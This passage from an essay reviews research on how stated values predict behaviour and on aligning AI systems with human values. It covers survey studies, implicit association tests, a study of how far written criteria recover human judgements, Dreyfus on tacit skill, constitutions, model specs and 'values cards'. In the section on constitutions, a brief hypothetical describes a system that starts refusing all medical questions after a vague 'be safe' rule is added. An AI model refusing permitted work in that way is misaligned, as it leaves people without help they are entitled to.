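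The third study compared general statements of values with specific ones. General concern for care and fairness barely predicted how often 2,379 people ate meat substitutes. Statements about animals, such as that society has a duty to promote their welfare, predicted it better and explained nearly 5 per cent more of the variation. But these statements hardly predicted how often people ate chicken, a behaviour that seems closely related.

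Larger collections of data show the direction of the relationship between values and behaviour more clearly than its strength. *Understanding prosocial and antisocial behaviours* (2024) used four datasets covering 176,216 people in 78 countries. People with values or traits focused on others generally scored higher on helpful behaviour and attitudes and lower on harmful ones, and this pattern was highly consistent across countries. A meta-analysis, *Applying Personal Values to Unveil Motivations Underlying Behaviors*, also covers both kinds of behaviour but mainly compares the motives behind them.

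### From a value to an intention to an act

A stated value can fail to affect behaviour at several points. Van den Berg and colleagues, following the psychologist James Rest, distinguish four steps. A person has to notice that the value is at stake, judge what it requires, form an intention to do it, and carry it out.

The host's skill lies mostly in the first two steps, where general words help least. Two people who notice the same thing may still draw opposite conclusions from the same value. In one of van den Berg and colleagues' examples, care for others leads one person to drive too fast to the hospital with her sick mother, and another to keep to the speed limit to avoid endangering anyone.

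Psychologists know most about the last step, from intention to behaviour. In 2002 Paschal Sheeran combined earlier meta-analyses and found an average correlation of 0.53 between the two, which means intentions explained about 28 per cent of the variation in later behaviour. General values explain far less, as expected, since an intention is about a specific act, such as giving blood on Tuesday. But part of the correlation may come from habit, because people who usually give blood also intend to.

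In 2006 Thomas Webb and Sheeran combined 47 experiments in which researchers had changed people's intentions, and compared those people's later behaviour with that of a control group. On average, intentions shifted by 0.66 of a standard deviation, but behaviour by only 0.36. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average treated person had a stronger intention than about 75 per cent of the control group, but acted on that intention more than only about 64 per cent did. The change in behaviour may overstate the effect of intentions, because some treatments could have changed behaviour in other ways, such as by teaching people a skill.

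People act on their intentions more often if they also decide when and where. A man who wants to see more of his mother might resolve, "If it is Sunday and I have finished lunch, I will drive over." Gollwitzer and Sheeran combined 94 tests of such plans in 2006 and found that they improved people's success in reaching their goals by about 0.65 standard deviations. Words can evidently guide action quite well when they name the occasion. But the man has to know the occasion in advance, and a host can't know in advance when a guest will fall silent.

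### Why the link may be weak

Any single act depends on much besides a person's values, such as tiredness or the weather, and these influences partly cancel out over many acts. If a value has a correlation of r with each of k acts, and the acts have an average correlation of c with each other, its correlation with their total is:

R = r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)c)

Suppose r is 0.2 and c is 0.15. With one act, the value explains 4 per cent of the variation. With twenty acts, R is about 0.46, and the value explains 21 per cent. In a small 1976 study, Russell Weigel and Lee Newman found an improvement of this kind. People's attitudes to the environment had an average correlation of about 0.3 with single actions, and a correlation of 0.62 with an index of all 14.

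This explanation only partly applies to the Dutch results, because van den Berg and colleagues asked about behaviour over weeks or months, not single occasions. But each question concerned one kind of behaviour, and someone who never volunteers for a charity may express the same value by helping her neighbours.

Short questionnaires also weaken the measured correlation. The European Social Survey uses only 21 items to measure ten values. The average reliability, or how well the items for one value agree with each other, is 0.57 out of 1. The measured correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the reliability, so a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.23.

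Circumstances can stop people from acting on what they care about. In van den Berg and colleagues' first study, 74 per cent of people gave no informal care, and many of them may have had no sick relative nearby. A son who lives abroad may care about his mother more than his brother does, even if the brother takes her shopping. Schwartz gives similar examples, such as parents who avoid risky activities because they have young children. He adds that people tend to give less importance to values they cannot pursue, but more to security and wealth when these are out of reach. If the son abroad comes to say that family matters less to him, his statement will match his behaviour more closely but may be a less accurate description of how much he cares.

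Behaviour can also change stated values. *Children's personal values and their behavior in the classroom* (2025) followed schoolchildren over time and found that their values mostly predicted their later behaviour, but their behaviour also predicted the values they later stated. Some of the correlation in other surveys may therefore come from people inferring their values from what they already do.

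Researchers and respondents may also disagree about which acts express a value. Ponizovskiy, Grigoryan and colleagues (2019) argue in *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation* that a value influences an act only if the person believes the act expresses it. According to *Values and Behavior Among Minorities in Southwest China*, Turkish people consider equality as important as people elsewhere do, but give less importance to equality between the sexes. A researcher who judged their commitment to equality by how couples share housework might wrongly conclude that they didn't mean what they said.

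Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, raise the same problem for AI systems. They consider Schwartz's theory a good starting point but too abstract to link directly to behaviour. In their example, two people both appeal to the good of the community, but one defends a polluting factory because it brings jobs and the other opposes it because it poisons the surroundings.

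Flattering self-reports could make the link between values and behaviour look weaker or stronger than it is. If nearly everyone claims to be kind, the scores hardly differ and can't predict much. But if some people exaggerate both their values and their good deeds, the two reports will agree even when neither is true. Van den Berg and colleagues suspect that many published correlations are too high because questions about behaviour, such as whether someone tries to help others, measure her self-image, which also shapes her answers about values. Bardi and Schwartz guarded against this by also having partners and peers rate behaviour.

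All of these explanations are compatible with the view that stated values represent care badly, and some evidence also supports that view. *Personality traits and personal values* (2015), a meta-analysis, found that values were more closely related to traits based on thinking than to traits based on emotion. Since Helm ties caring to emotions, he would expect this result if questionnaires measured opinions better than care. But the emotional traits in such research concern how readily a person becomes anxious or cheerful in general. They don't show what she is anxious about, and a calm woman may care as much about her children as a nervous one.

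Stated values predict behaviour better for people who hold them strongly. Lee, Bardi and colleagues, in *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought*, proposed that a value's link with behaviour grows with its importance to the person. *How Far Into the Future Can Values Predict Behavior* (2024) tested this over time with 2,333 to 3,135 Australian adults. Highly important values correlated more strongly with behaviour one and two years later than less important values did. The same was true of charitable donations and the values of tradition and universalism. An average correlation can therefore hide the difference between a few people whose answers are quite informative and many who gave a middling answer to a question that hardly concerned them.

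### Whether indirect measures do better

If people can't or won't say what matters to them, a test that doesn't ask them might reveal it. The best-known such test is the Implicit Association Test, which the psychologist Anthony Greenwald and colleagues introduced in 1998. A person uses two keys to sort words or pictures into categories as fast as possible. In one round, for example, young faces and pleasant words share one key, and old faces and unpleasant words share the other. Another round reverses the pairings. If someone is faster in the first round, researchers infer that she associates pleasant things more readily with youth than with old age, whatever she says about old people.

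In 2009 Greenwald and colleagues combined 122 reports on the Implicit Association Test. Test scores had an average correlation of 0.27 with behaviour or other outcomes, compared with 0.36 for self-reports in the same studies. The test did better than self-reports on attitudes to race, where people have reason to hide their views. In 2013 Frederick Oswald and colleagues re-examined the studies on race and ethnicity, added others, and found correlations of only about 0.15. They concluded that the test predicted behaviour no better than simple questionnaires.

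In 2019, Benedek Kurdi and colleagues reviewed 217 reports on attitudes to social groups. Indirect and direct measures of attitudes each slightly improved predictions of behavior beyond what the other could predict, but results varied enormously between studies. The average correlation between indirect measures and behavior was 0.37 in a small set of studies with the most suitable methods, and 0.02 in another small set with the least suitable. Most of the studies were far too small to detect such effects reliably.

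Changing people's scores on indirect measures does not seem to change what they do, either. In 2019, Patrick Forscher and colleagues combined 492 studies of procedures meant to change these scores. Many of the procedures worked, at least briefly, but the changes in scores did not lead to corresponding changes in behaviour. By contrast, a change in what people said they would do was followed by a change about half as large in what they did.

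These findings count against assuming that a hidden measure must predict behaviour well because stated values predict it weakly. They don't rule out other indirect measures of care, because the test measures quick associations, mostly about groups. A son might quickly pair "mother" with pleasant words and still forget to ring her. A closer measure of his care would be whether he notices that she sounds tired on the phone and worries about it afterwards.

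## Computational tests of how much human judgement written criteria recover

Survey researchers ask people what they value and compare the answers with their behaviour. Some computer scientists have instead started with a record of people's choices, written down criteria that might explain them, and counted how many of the choices the criteria predict.

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tested this with 317 million existing judgements of 2.8 million texts. Editors had accepted or rejected the texts, juries had given them prizes, and readers had voted for them. The texts come from coding, mathematics, law and policy, academic research, journalism, fiction and humour. The researchers set 42 prediction tasks, such as whether a conference would accept a paper, and could calculate a gap for 28 of them. They withdrew a task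 on patents after finding that the data revealed the answer.

### Three predictions of the same verdict

In each task, the researchers compared three ways of predicting the judgements. The first uses only programs that check, for example, whether a software change makes a failing test pass. The second adds written criteria, such as "brief, inevitable, clear argument" for an answer to a mathematics question. A language model scores every text on every criterion, and another model combines the scores. The third, called the full model, is a language model trained directly on the texts and their outcomes. One version also receives the criteria scores, and the researchers use whichever version does better.

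Each method's score is how often it ranks a randomly chosen winner above a randomly chosen loser. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect method gives 1.

Suppose a magazine prints some of the recipes its readers send in. Someone makes 100 pairs, each with one printed and one rejected recipe, and uses each method to pick the printed one. Programs get 58 pairs right, programs and written criteria together get 68, and the full model gets 80. Guessing would get about 50, so programs and criteria together gain 18 pairs over guessing, and the full model gains 30. Programs and criteria therefore recover 60 per cent of the full model's gain, and the articulability gap is the other 40 per cent.

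In one of the real tasks, predicting which stories Reddit readers would vote for, the scores were 0.609, 0.665 and 0.792. The criteria recovered 57 per cent of what the full model did.

These percentages compare the criteria with the full model, which itself misses a great deal. When the researchers used the recommendations of half of a paper's reviewers to predict whether the conference accepted it, the predictions scored 0.881. The full model scored 0.777, but it was given only the abstract and some basic details.

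### Finding criteria and removing false cues

Most of the criteria came from automatic methods. In one, a language model is given texts with their outcomes and proposes criteria that would predict those outcomes. It is then given the texts whose outcomes it mispredicted and proposes more. Another method finds numerical patterns that separate winners from losers, and a language model tries to name what the texts that fit each pattern have in common. The researchers also used 53,413 criteria collected from sources such as marking schemes, professional guidance and community rules. They kept rewriting the instructions for each criterion until the judge applied it consistently.

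A model that learns from outcomes can pick up cues unrelated to quality. On a question-and-answer site, for example, an answer's position on the page helps predict its votes. If the full model relied on such cues, the gap would look too large.

The researchers looked for these cues in several ways. They scrambled the words of each text to destroy any argument it contained. If a criterion that supposedly measured argument still separated winners from losers, it was probably measuring length or vocabulary. They also checked whether each criterion still worked among texts of similar length or from the same period. Finally, a language model judged whether each remaining cue concerned the quality of the work or only its circumstances. To test the procedure, the researchers added a footnote mark to 55 per cent of the successful jokes and 15 per cent of the others. The procedure detected the mark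 even when they disguised it as a criterion called "typographic closure after the punchline".

After finding a false cue, they deleted it from the texts, compared only texts that shared it, or subtracted its estimated effect from the scores. For the Reddit stories, subtracting 70 such cues lowered the full model's score from 0.79 to about 0.74. If the criteria's score stayed the same, the gap would shrink from 43 to about 31 per cent. But the criteria may depend on some of the same cues, and the subtraction also removes some real quality, since longer stories can also be better.

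### What undiscovered criteria could add

The gap might also exist because the researchers stopped looking for criteria too soon. To estimate what they had missed, they borrowed a method from ecology for counting unseen species. If half the animals in the latest trap belong to new species, many more species probably remain to be found.

Let μ be the share of proposals in the last round of searching that no earlier round had produced, and let G be the amount the search has added to the score. If the most valuable criteria tend to turn up first, the undiscovered ones can add at most:

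G × μ / (1 − μ)

For the Reddit stories, G was 0.015 and μ was 0.367, so the limit is 0.015 × 0.367 / 0.633, or about 0.009. Adding this to 0.665 gives 0.674, far below the full model's 0.792. A language model can always generate another criterion, so the share of new proposals did not fall steadily as the search went on, but later proposals added almost nothing.

This limit is less reliable than the paper's main text suggests. The researchers tested it by pretending they had stopped at an earlier round and checking whether later gains stayed within the limit. They write in a footnote that it held at all 30 test points, but a table in their appendix shows that it held at only 18. Most of the failures came early in a search, and from the third round onwards the limit held at 13 of 16 points.

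Other methods found criteria the researchers had missed, which is a stronger reason for doubt. Adding criteria from published discovery methods raised the score for stories by 0.038, four times the supposed limit, and the gain exceeded the limit on ten of the 13 tasks. With these criteria and an allowance for undiscovered ones, the average gap fell from 38 to 21 per cent. The gap disappeared for the BBC's most-read articles and fell to 27 per cent for the Reddit stories. So a good part of the original gap came from an incomplete search, although no set of criteria that anyone tried matched the full model on any task.

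Both the written criteria and the full model could still score higher. The judge applying the criteria was an open model with 31 billion parameters, much weaker than the strongest models of 2026. When the researchers used weaker judges for the jokes, the criteria's score fell by 0.05 to 0.07, so a stronger judge might raise it. The full model was still getting better at predicting story votes as the researchers gave it more examples.

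### Results by field

These are some of the results from before the researchers added the other methods' criteria. The software figure is provisional because they had not trained that model in their standard way.

| What people judged | Programs | With written criteria | Full model | Articulability gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit stories (votes) | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 43% |
| Research papers (citations) | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 42% |
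| Software changes (accepted or not) | 0.550 | 0.638 | 0.692 | 28% |
| Mathematics answers (votes) | 0.575 | 0.640 | 0.688 | 26% |
| Jokes (votes) | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 15% |
| Public comments on proposed rules (agency replied or not) | 0.711 | 0.791 | 0.832 | 12% |
| Programming answers (reward offered by a user of the site) | 0.739 | 0.787 | 0.811 | 8% |

In coding, mathematics, journalism and law, criteria typically recovered at least 85 per cent of what the full model did. The gaps were largest in fiction and academic research. Spangher and colleagues suggest that researchers learn the standards of small, closed communities by taking part in them, which would make those standards hard to write down.

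In the paper's introduction, the researchers group humour with fiction and peer review as fields where criteria recover only 61 to 85 per cent, and then call it highly articulable. Both descriptions are correct because humour is at the top of that range, with a median of 85 per cent. Programs can check less in humour than in coding or law, and on their own they recovered a median of only 30 per cent.

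The 85 per cent probably overstates how much of a joke's appeal anyone has put into words. One of the two strongest criteria was "misdirection/reveal", which describes how many jokes work. The other was "virality/shareability", for which the judge has to guess whether people will pass the joke on, and that is close to being asked for the answer. A language model can guess well because it has read so much of what people find funny, much as the host's old friend could follow "Be tactful" because she already gave similar dinners. Spangher and colleagues accept that how much criteria can convey depends on who applies them. This is also true of human judges. In research the paper cites, food-safety inspectors applied one written code to identical conditions and disagreed 60 per cent of the time. Reviewing each other's work reduced the disagreement, but adding rules did not.

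### Who judges, and what they judge

The gaps were largest for readers' votes and smallest for selections by editors and juries. Across the 28 tasks, the number of people behind each judgement correlated at 0.46 with the size of the gap. The researchers connect this correlation with Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge.

However, they admit in an appendix that this correlation mostly reflects the difference between votes and other judgements. One person accepts an answer to her own question, a few reviewers assess a paper, and a crowd votes on a story. Unlike a crowd, an editor may also have to defend her choices, which gives her a reason to use criteria she can state. The study cannot separate this effect from that of the number of people judging.

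Disagreement between groups can also cause part of a gap. The researchers tried to predict which posts moderators would remove from four Reddit communities. When they gave each criterion the same weight in all four, the programs and criteria together scored 0.606. When they fitted the weights to the books community alone, the same criteria scored 0.837 there. The moderators' standards were fairly easy to state, but no single statement suited every community. Separate models for each subfield did not help in eight other tasks, so disagreement doesn't explain the gap in general.

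The gap also varied with what people were judging. It averaged 30 per cent for whole works, such as stories and papers, and 13 per cent for responses to a particular question or proposal. The researchers noticed this difference only after seeing the results, so it needs a fresh test. For papers, one possible reason is that originality depends on what other people have published, which a judge reading a single abstract may not know. When the researchers gave the criteria-based model information about how similar papers had fared, the gap for citations shrank by 46 per cent.

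Two people also read 50 texts from each task that the full model rated much higher than the criteria did. They often noticed clear writing, a surprising turn or a new idea. They could name these qualities but found it hard to describe them further.

### Choosing by stated criteria

In 16 tasks, the researchers knew which text people had chosen from a group, such as several answers to one question. The full model identified the chosen text more often than the criteria did in 13 of them. When the two favored different papers, the full model's choice was the more highly cited one 4.4 times as often as the criteria's choice. For stories, the ratio was 1.5 to 1.

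The researchers then asked what would happen if developers used criteria to select text written by language models. Three language models produced 18 responses to each prompt, and the criteria and the full model each ranked them. On average, the full model's first choice was at about the 70th percentile of the criteria's ranking, while the criteria's first choice was only at about the 60th percentile of the full model's. For a prompt about a necromancer, the criteria favoured a scene between a master and an apprentice, half of it dialogue, with rising tension and a payoff, while the full model favoured a quiet first-person account with no dialogue.

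Texts chosen by the stated criteria lose more on the full model's score than texts chosen by the full model lose on the criteria. The researchers compare this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. But some of the imbalance follows from how they built the full model, which could take the criteria into account, while a ranking by the criteria ignored everything else. The researchers did not ask readers which generated texts they preferred, or train a language model on either ranking. The result gives a reason to expect that training on written criteria would push out unlisted qualities, but it doesn't show that this happens.

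### Public verdicts and personal care

Spangher and colleagues tested explanations for the gap other than tacit knowledge, such as a poor judge or badly worded criteria, and concluded that these could not account for all of it. They do not claim that the gap is tacit knowledge, and an explanation they didn't test could still account for it. For example, no expert wrote criteria for the study, and an experienced fiction editor might have written better ones.

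The gap is also weak evidence of what any one person cares about. The researchers divide each judgement into a part that programs can predict, a part that written criteria add, a part that only the full model adds, and a remainder they call "noise & personal preference". A reader whose grandmother has just died may vote for every story with a grandmother in it. Her votes are evidence of what matters to her, but they fall into the remainder unless many other readers vote the same way. Most votes are weaker evidence than hers, since people can enjoy a joke and vote for it without caring about it.

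The models also have access only to the text. The researchers had transcripts of 72 sketches from the American television programme *Saturday Night Live*, which broadcast some and cut the others after the dress rehearsal. Neither programs nor written criteria could distinguish the broadcast sketches from the cut ones. The sample is too small to rule out a modest difference in the scripts, but the result is unsurprising if the producers were responding to timing and performance. A transcript of the host's dinner would likewise omit the guest's silence, or record it only as a gap between other people's remarks.

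### Compressing preferences into principles

Other researchers turn preferences into written principles because people can read and correct a page of principles, but not the millions of numbers inside a reward model.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) starts with pairs of answers and a record of which answer in each pair people preferred. A language model proposes principles that might explain the choices. The method groups similar principles, keeps one from each group, and discards those that fail a test. A language model then judges the same pairs using only the remaining principles, and the researchers count how many of the original choices it reproduces. The choices it misses are a rough measure of what the principles lost, but some misses come from people's inconsistencies or the model's mistakes.

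*Auto-Rubric* (2025) writes criteria for individual pairs, then compresses them into a small set that covers as many cases as possible. Some criteria keep details of the case they came from, which help the judge reason by analogy. The list therefore also works partly as a set of examples, like the host's descriptions of particular evenings.

General criteria tend to do worse than specific ones. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), models trained on medical and scientific questions did worse with a fixed list of general criteria than with criteria written for each question, because the fixed list missed what each question required. Similarly, in the Dutch surveys, statements about animals predicted who ate meat substitutes better than statements about care in general. But criteria for one medical question may be little use for the next, so someone has to keep writing new ones, which also takes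 judgement.

Written criteria can also make a judgement worse. *C2* (2026) tested a reward model that reasons before choosing between two answers. The model chose less accurately when it wrote its own criteria first. This resembles the jam experiment, in which students who wrote down their reasons agreed less with the experts, though the cause may differ. The researchers then trained a model on a mixture of helpful and misleading criteria, and it did as well as a version that used criteria from a model four times its size.

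*OpenRubrics* (2025) tests criteria by checking whether a model that uses them makes the same choices as people did, and filters out those that fail. This is sensible for training, but anyone who looked only at the criteria that passed would overestimate how well words capture people's preferences.

### Dreyfus's argument about machines

People can teach through examples what they can't put into words, and the full model suggests that a machine can learn this way too, since it learned something about which stories readers like that no one's list of criteria recovered. This fits the pattern argument, which says that people can learn to apply a word to new cases only if the old cases have something in common. In one sense the pattern is even written down in the full model, as roughly eight billion numbers. Although anyone can copy these numbers, nobody could find out what makes a story good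 by reading them.

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Hubert Dreyfus criticised researchers who hoped to build intelligent machines out of facts and explicit rules. He argued that people don't handle everyday situations by following such rules, and that a machine with a long list of rules would still need a way to pick out the ones that mattered at the moment. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart predicted that programs built from experts' rules would be competent at best. Spangher and colleagues' results partly support them, since programs recovered only 37 per cent of what the full model did for the Reddit stories. But the full model is also a machine, so the results don't show that machines are limited to what people can state as rules.

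Dreyfus did not rest his case on that conclusion. By the 1992 edition of his book, he accepted that neural networks, the kind of program behind today's language models, could learn from examples without being given rules. He objected instead that any set of examples can be continued in many ways, as Wittgenstein's pupil showed, and that a network would continue them as people do only if it shared people's needs, purposes and kind of body. The full model is evidence against this as a general requirement, because it has no body yet ranks new stories the way readers did in about four pairs out of five. However, it was trained on a huge amount of human writing before it was trained on any votes, and it may have learned people's sense of what resembles what from writers who had bodies and needs. Dreyfus could also point out that judging a finished text is much easier than knowing what to do at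 a dinner.

Chuma and colleagues argue that when a machine learns a skill, the tacit part of the skill moves into the machine rather than disappearing. They begin with a puzzle from Plato's *Meno*: how can people search for something if they don't know what it is? Polanyi's answer was that they already have a tacit sense of what the solution will be like. The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon thought they need only a way to produce candidates and a test that recognises a solution, with rules of thumb to guide the search. AlphaProof, a system that proves mathematical theorems, works much as Simon described. A trained network proposes steps, and a separate program checks the proof. But the guidance comes from the network's learned numbers, which nobody can put into words, rather than from stated rules of thumb. The paper is speculative, and two of its four authors work for a company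 that sells the memory system it promotes, but this point does not depend on the product.

The skill is harder to question if it is stored in model parameters that no one can interpret. The host's brother can ask him why he always directs serious questions to the men, and a magazine's writers can object to a criterion on its list. A model trained on the host's dinners would learn that habit along with his tact, and his guests would have no stated reason to dispute.

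Dreyfus's remark about needs also still matters, because caring about a guest involves more than predicting what will put her at ease. The host's brother might be able to use a model trained on a thousand of the host's dinners to decide when to change the subject. But that training gives no reason to think the model would be relieved when the guest brightened, and on Helm's account such relief is part of caring about her.

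## Aligning AI systems with stated values

A developer may want an AI system to treat a guest well without needing it to feel relieved when her mood improves. To train such a system, the developer needs some record of what people care about. Researchers have used written principles, comparisons between answers and, more recently, structured descriptions of what people look for when they choose. They often don't explain what they think values are.

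### What alignment researchers mean by values

Smart and colleagues began their review with 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited four well-known works on training with human preferences. They ranked these papers by citations and dropped those that mentioned value alignment only in passing, which left 94. Two co-authors read each remaining paper and answered 13 questions about it, such as whether it treats values as measurable and whose values it means. After a first reading, they noticed how few papers defined values, so they added the question of whether a paper does.

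Smart and colleagues found that 79 per cent of the papers neither defined nor described values, and 82 per cent used preferences in place of values. Only 9 per cent based values on principles. In 91 per cent, the researchers did not say which group's values they meant. Smart and colleagues also rated the account of values as "thin" (purely a matter of scoring and calculating) in 66 per cent of the papers and "thick" (describing values as part of life in a particular society) in 3 per cent.

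The two readers of a paper gave the same answer to the thin-or-thick question only 52.8 per cent of the time. Some of that agreement would have happened by luck, so researchers often report a corrected figure, Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when agreement is perfect. Here it averaged 0.24. It was 0.22 for whether a paper defined values, though the readers agreed 75 per cent of the time. Smart and colleagues report overall agreement of around 85 per cent, but the 15 rows of their table average 70 per cent.

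The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but thick accounts seem to be rare. If only 3 per cent of all answers were "thick", most of the disagreements must have been over whether an account was thin or too unclear to classify, though readers could also answer "not applicable". *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* gives some independent support, because its 172 papers came mainly from a database search rather than from citations of work on preferences. It found that definitions of value alignment were often shallow and sometimes missing, even though the researchers had looked for papers that tried to define it.

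A paper about a training method may not need a theory of values. Smart and colleagues quote researchers who wrote "No need to solve human values" because they only wanted to align a model well enough to avoid catastrophe. That position is reasonable for their purpose, but less so for a company that sells its product as aligned with human values. According to Smart and colleagues, the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models to provide access to its archives because of such a claim, which nobody had independently evaluated.

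### What comparisons of answers leave out

If 60 per cent of raters prefer a blunt answer to a gentle one, the Bradley–Terry formula scores the blunt answer about 0.41 points higher (the natural logarithm of 0.6 / 0.4). The gap is the same whether all the raters are nearly indifferent or six in ten always want bluntness and the other four hate it. Training then pushes the language model towards bluntness for everyone, which hardly matters if people are indifferent but is bad for those who hate it.

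Scores also omit people's reasons. Edelman and colleagues give the example of someone who puts her career before relationships. Her choices look the same whether she is ambitious or giving in to pressure from others. Likewise, one group may rank free speech above moderating harmful posts because open debate helps people find the truth, while another may rank moderation higher because abuse drives people out of the debate. The two groups could argue about these reasons and perhaps change their minds, but a model of their preferences contains only two opposite rankings.

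Economists have tried to correct preferences by excluding choices that people make under conditions such as addiction. Edelman and colleagues reply that someone still has to decide what counts as addiction, and preferences alone can't settle that. Developers also have to decide which comparisons to ask for. To learn whether a woman values integrity, they might ask her to choose between a kind lie and a painful truth, but they would already need some idea of integrity to think of the question.

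The raters may not represent many people either. Only 29 of the 94 papers gave the number of raters, and it was usually below 100. Smart and colleagues add that many conversations in preference datasets are close to nonsense, so raters have to pick the less absurd of two answers.

Comparisons have one advantage over the alternatives: a rater who finds an answer condescending can rank it lower even if they can't say what makes it so. The articulability gap suggests that models learn a good deal from such judgements.

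### Constitutions and model specifications

Written principles can include the reasons that comparisons leave out. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its earlier constitution, a list of separate principles, with a long document that explains why Claude should behave in certain ways. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models need to "apply broad principles rather than mechanically follow specific rules" to show good judgement in new situations. Anthropic also uses the document in training, and its announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, explains that this affected how the company wrote it.

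Anthropic's approach in *Claude's constitution* is close to McDowell's view of virtue. The company generally prefers good values and judgement to strict rules. By good values it means "genuine care and ethical motivation", together with the practical wisdom to apply them, rather than a fixed list of correct values. It keeps firm rules for cases where errors would be very serious, where a model's judgement may not be reliable enough, or where people could exploit the lack of a commitment. Lawfare compares this preference for judgement to Aristotle's practical wisdom and quotes Anthropic's hope that Claude will understand the considerations so well that "it could construct any rules we might come up with itself".

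Anthropic accepts that relying on judgement makes a model less predictable and harder to evaluate. The host may get a better evening by telling his brother to use his judgement than by giving him ten rules, but he will find it harder to check afterwards whether his brother followed instructions.

The Model Spec is OpenAI's formal framework for how its models should behave (OpenAI, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). It covers conflicting instructions, risky situations and sensitive topics, and sets defaults for such things as honesty and style. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests that measure how well OpenAI's models follow it. Such tests can detect when a model departs from the text, but they don't measure whether the text represents what people care about.

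Edelman and colleagues doubt that plain text can guide a model reliably. They imagine a student who asks an AI system for the answers to a take-home exam. If the system's only instruction is to be helpful, it could give her the answers so that she passes, refuse so that she learns, or explain the ideas without giving the answers. It is also hard to predict how a new principle will interact with the old ones. If developers later add "but be safe" because of some unrelated harm, the system may start refusing all medical questions.

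This criticism is strongest against short lists. Edelman and colleagues published it a month before Anthropic's new constitution, which explains its principles, ranks priorities and includes worked examples. They exempt the law from their criticism because it has precedents and procedures for interpretation, and the new constitution is at least a step in that direction. But explaining why helpfulness and honesty matter does not settle every case where they conflict.

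### Values as things people attend to

In *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* (2024), Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman tried to give values more structure. They start from Charles Taylor's work on strong evaluation and define values as criteria people use in choosing that are not merely means to an end. For example, someone who wants to catch up with an old friend looks for a restaurant that is open and quiet enough for an intimate talk. Intimacy counts as a value because it is part of what she values in the friendship, while the restaurant being open is only a practical requirement.

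To find out what someone values, the researchers ask what she pays attention to when she makes a choice, then keep only the things she considers part of living well. They define a value as a set of such things that a person often attends to together. They write each value on a "values card" with a title, a one-sentence summary and a short list.

A single word can turn into several cards, so three people could all say "I value honesty" and be looking for different things. One card for honesty, "Epistemic Humility", involves looking for doubts about a claim that arise from the methods behind it. Another, "Honest Exchange", concerns openings for the other person to contribute and phrasing that prevents misunderstanding. A third, "Embodied Authenticity", includes bodily sensations of openness or constriction that show whether the speaker fully means what she is saying.

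The researchers tested the method on 500 Americans recruited online to match the population in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions that someone might ask ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl is considering an abortion and asks what to do. In another, a parent wants a ten-year-old to behave and do his homework. In the third, someone asks what weapons the rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. A chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what ChatGPT should consider in its answer.

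Participants usually began with a goal, a rule or a slogan. The chatbot then asked what good the rule protects, when they had lived by it, or what someone they admired would pay attention to. In this way, 97 per cent of participants arrived at a card.

### From a slogan to a card

One participant first answered the abortion question by saying that life is sacred and the girl "would be committing murder". When the chatbot asked for a personal story, she quoted the commandment against killing. When it asked again, she recalled being scared and worried in college when she once thought she was pregnant. She said she would have had an abortion because she was more concerned about herself. Now she thinks of how others would feel, and she reads the Bible when she doesn't know what to do.

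The chatbot turned this into a card called "Religious Adherence", with the summary that ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. The card lists four things to attend to:

- situations in which the user's beliefs guide her decisions
- feelings of loyalty and blessing when she follows religious principles
- actions that fit her beliefs
- the consequences of not following them

The participant agreed with the card, but only for Christians. She believed other religions were false, so helping a Muslim or a Buddhist follow theirs would violate her faith. The chatbot replied that her card would not guide conversations with everyone, which is hard to reconcile with the study's aim of building a shared guide for a model. She objected again but eventually said yes, "but only with fellow Christians". The chatbot thanked her and ended the interview.

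The card is less of a slogan than the participant's first answer, but it omits her fear, her thoughts about other people and the one condition she insisted on. A chatbot that followed the card would look for religious beliefs in the girl's message. The participant knew from experience that the girl might be frightened, but nothing on the card would prompt the chatbot to notice this.

A better card in the same format for the host's kindness might list signs that a guest has dropped out of the conversation, subjects she talks about easily, and moments when a change of subject would pass unnoticed. This would have helped his brother more than "be kind", because he would have known not to question a quiet guest across the table. But he would still have had to recognise such a moment when it came. For the question about homework, one of the study's cards tells ChatGPT to look for moments when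 "the user's eyes light up with interest". A teacher could use that advice, but a chatbot can't if it receives only typed messages.

### The moral graph

The cards alone don't show which value to follow when two conflict. The researchers asked participants to judge which values were wiser for a particular context, such as advising someone in distress. One value counts as wiser than another if a person who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other, because the wiser value clarifies what really mattered or balances the other with something else. GPT-4 wrote short stories about fictional people who moved from one value to another, and each participant read three and said whether the person had become wiser. If most agreed, the researchers drew an arrow between the two cards. They called the resulting network of 85 values and 100 arrows a moral graph.

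In one story, a parent who has tried to instil discipline decides that his real aim was for his son to feel a sense of achievement, and that curiosity would serve this better. Participants accepted this change as a gain in wisdom. They did not consider either curiosity or a healthy family environment wiser than the other, since each matters in its own way.

The researchers ranked the cards with PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, in which a link from an important page counts for more. Suppose people judge A wiser than B, and D wiser than A. With PageRank's usual settings, D gets about 47 per cent of the total score, A 34 per cent and B 18 per cent. D comes first even if many more people voted on A and B, because it receives part of the score that A gained from B.

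The researchers hoped this would help the values of people with relevant experience rise in the ranking. In about 60 interviews, participants mentioned having had or considered an abortion, and their most common value was "Informed Autonomy". As more votes came in, that value rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly in a simple vote count. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one value in one scenario.

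About 89 per cent of participants felt well represented by the process, and 89 per cent thought their own value had ended up in a fair position, between a card that others judged wiser and one judged less wise. Participants also rated the process above two 300-person online deliberations in which members of the public wrote and voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave.

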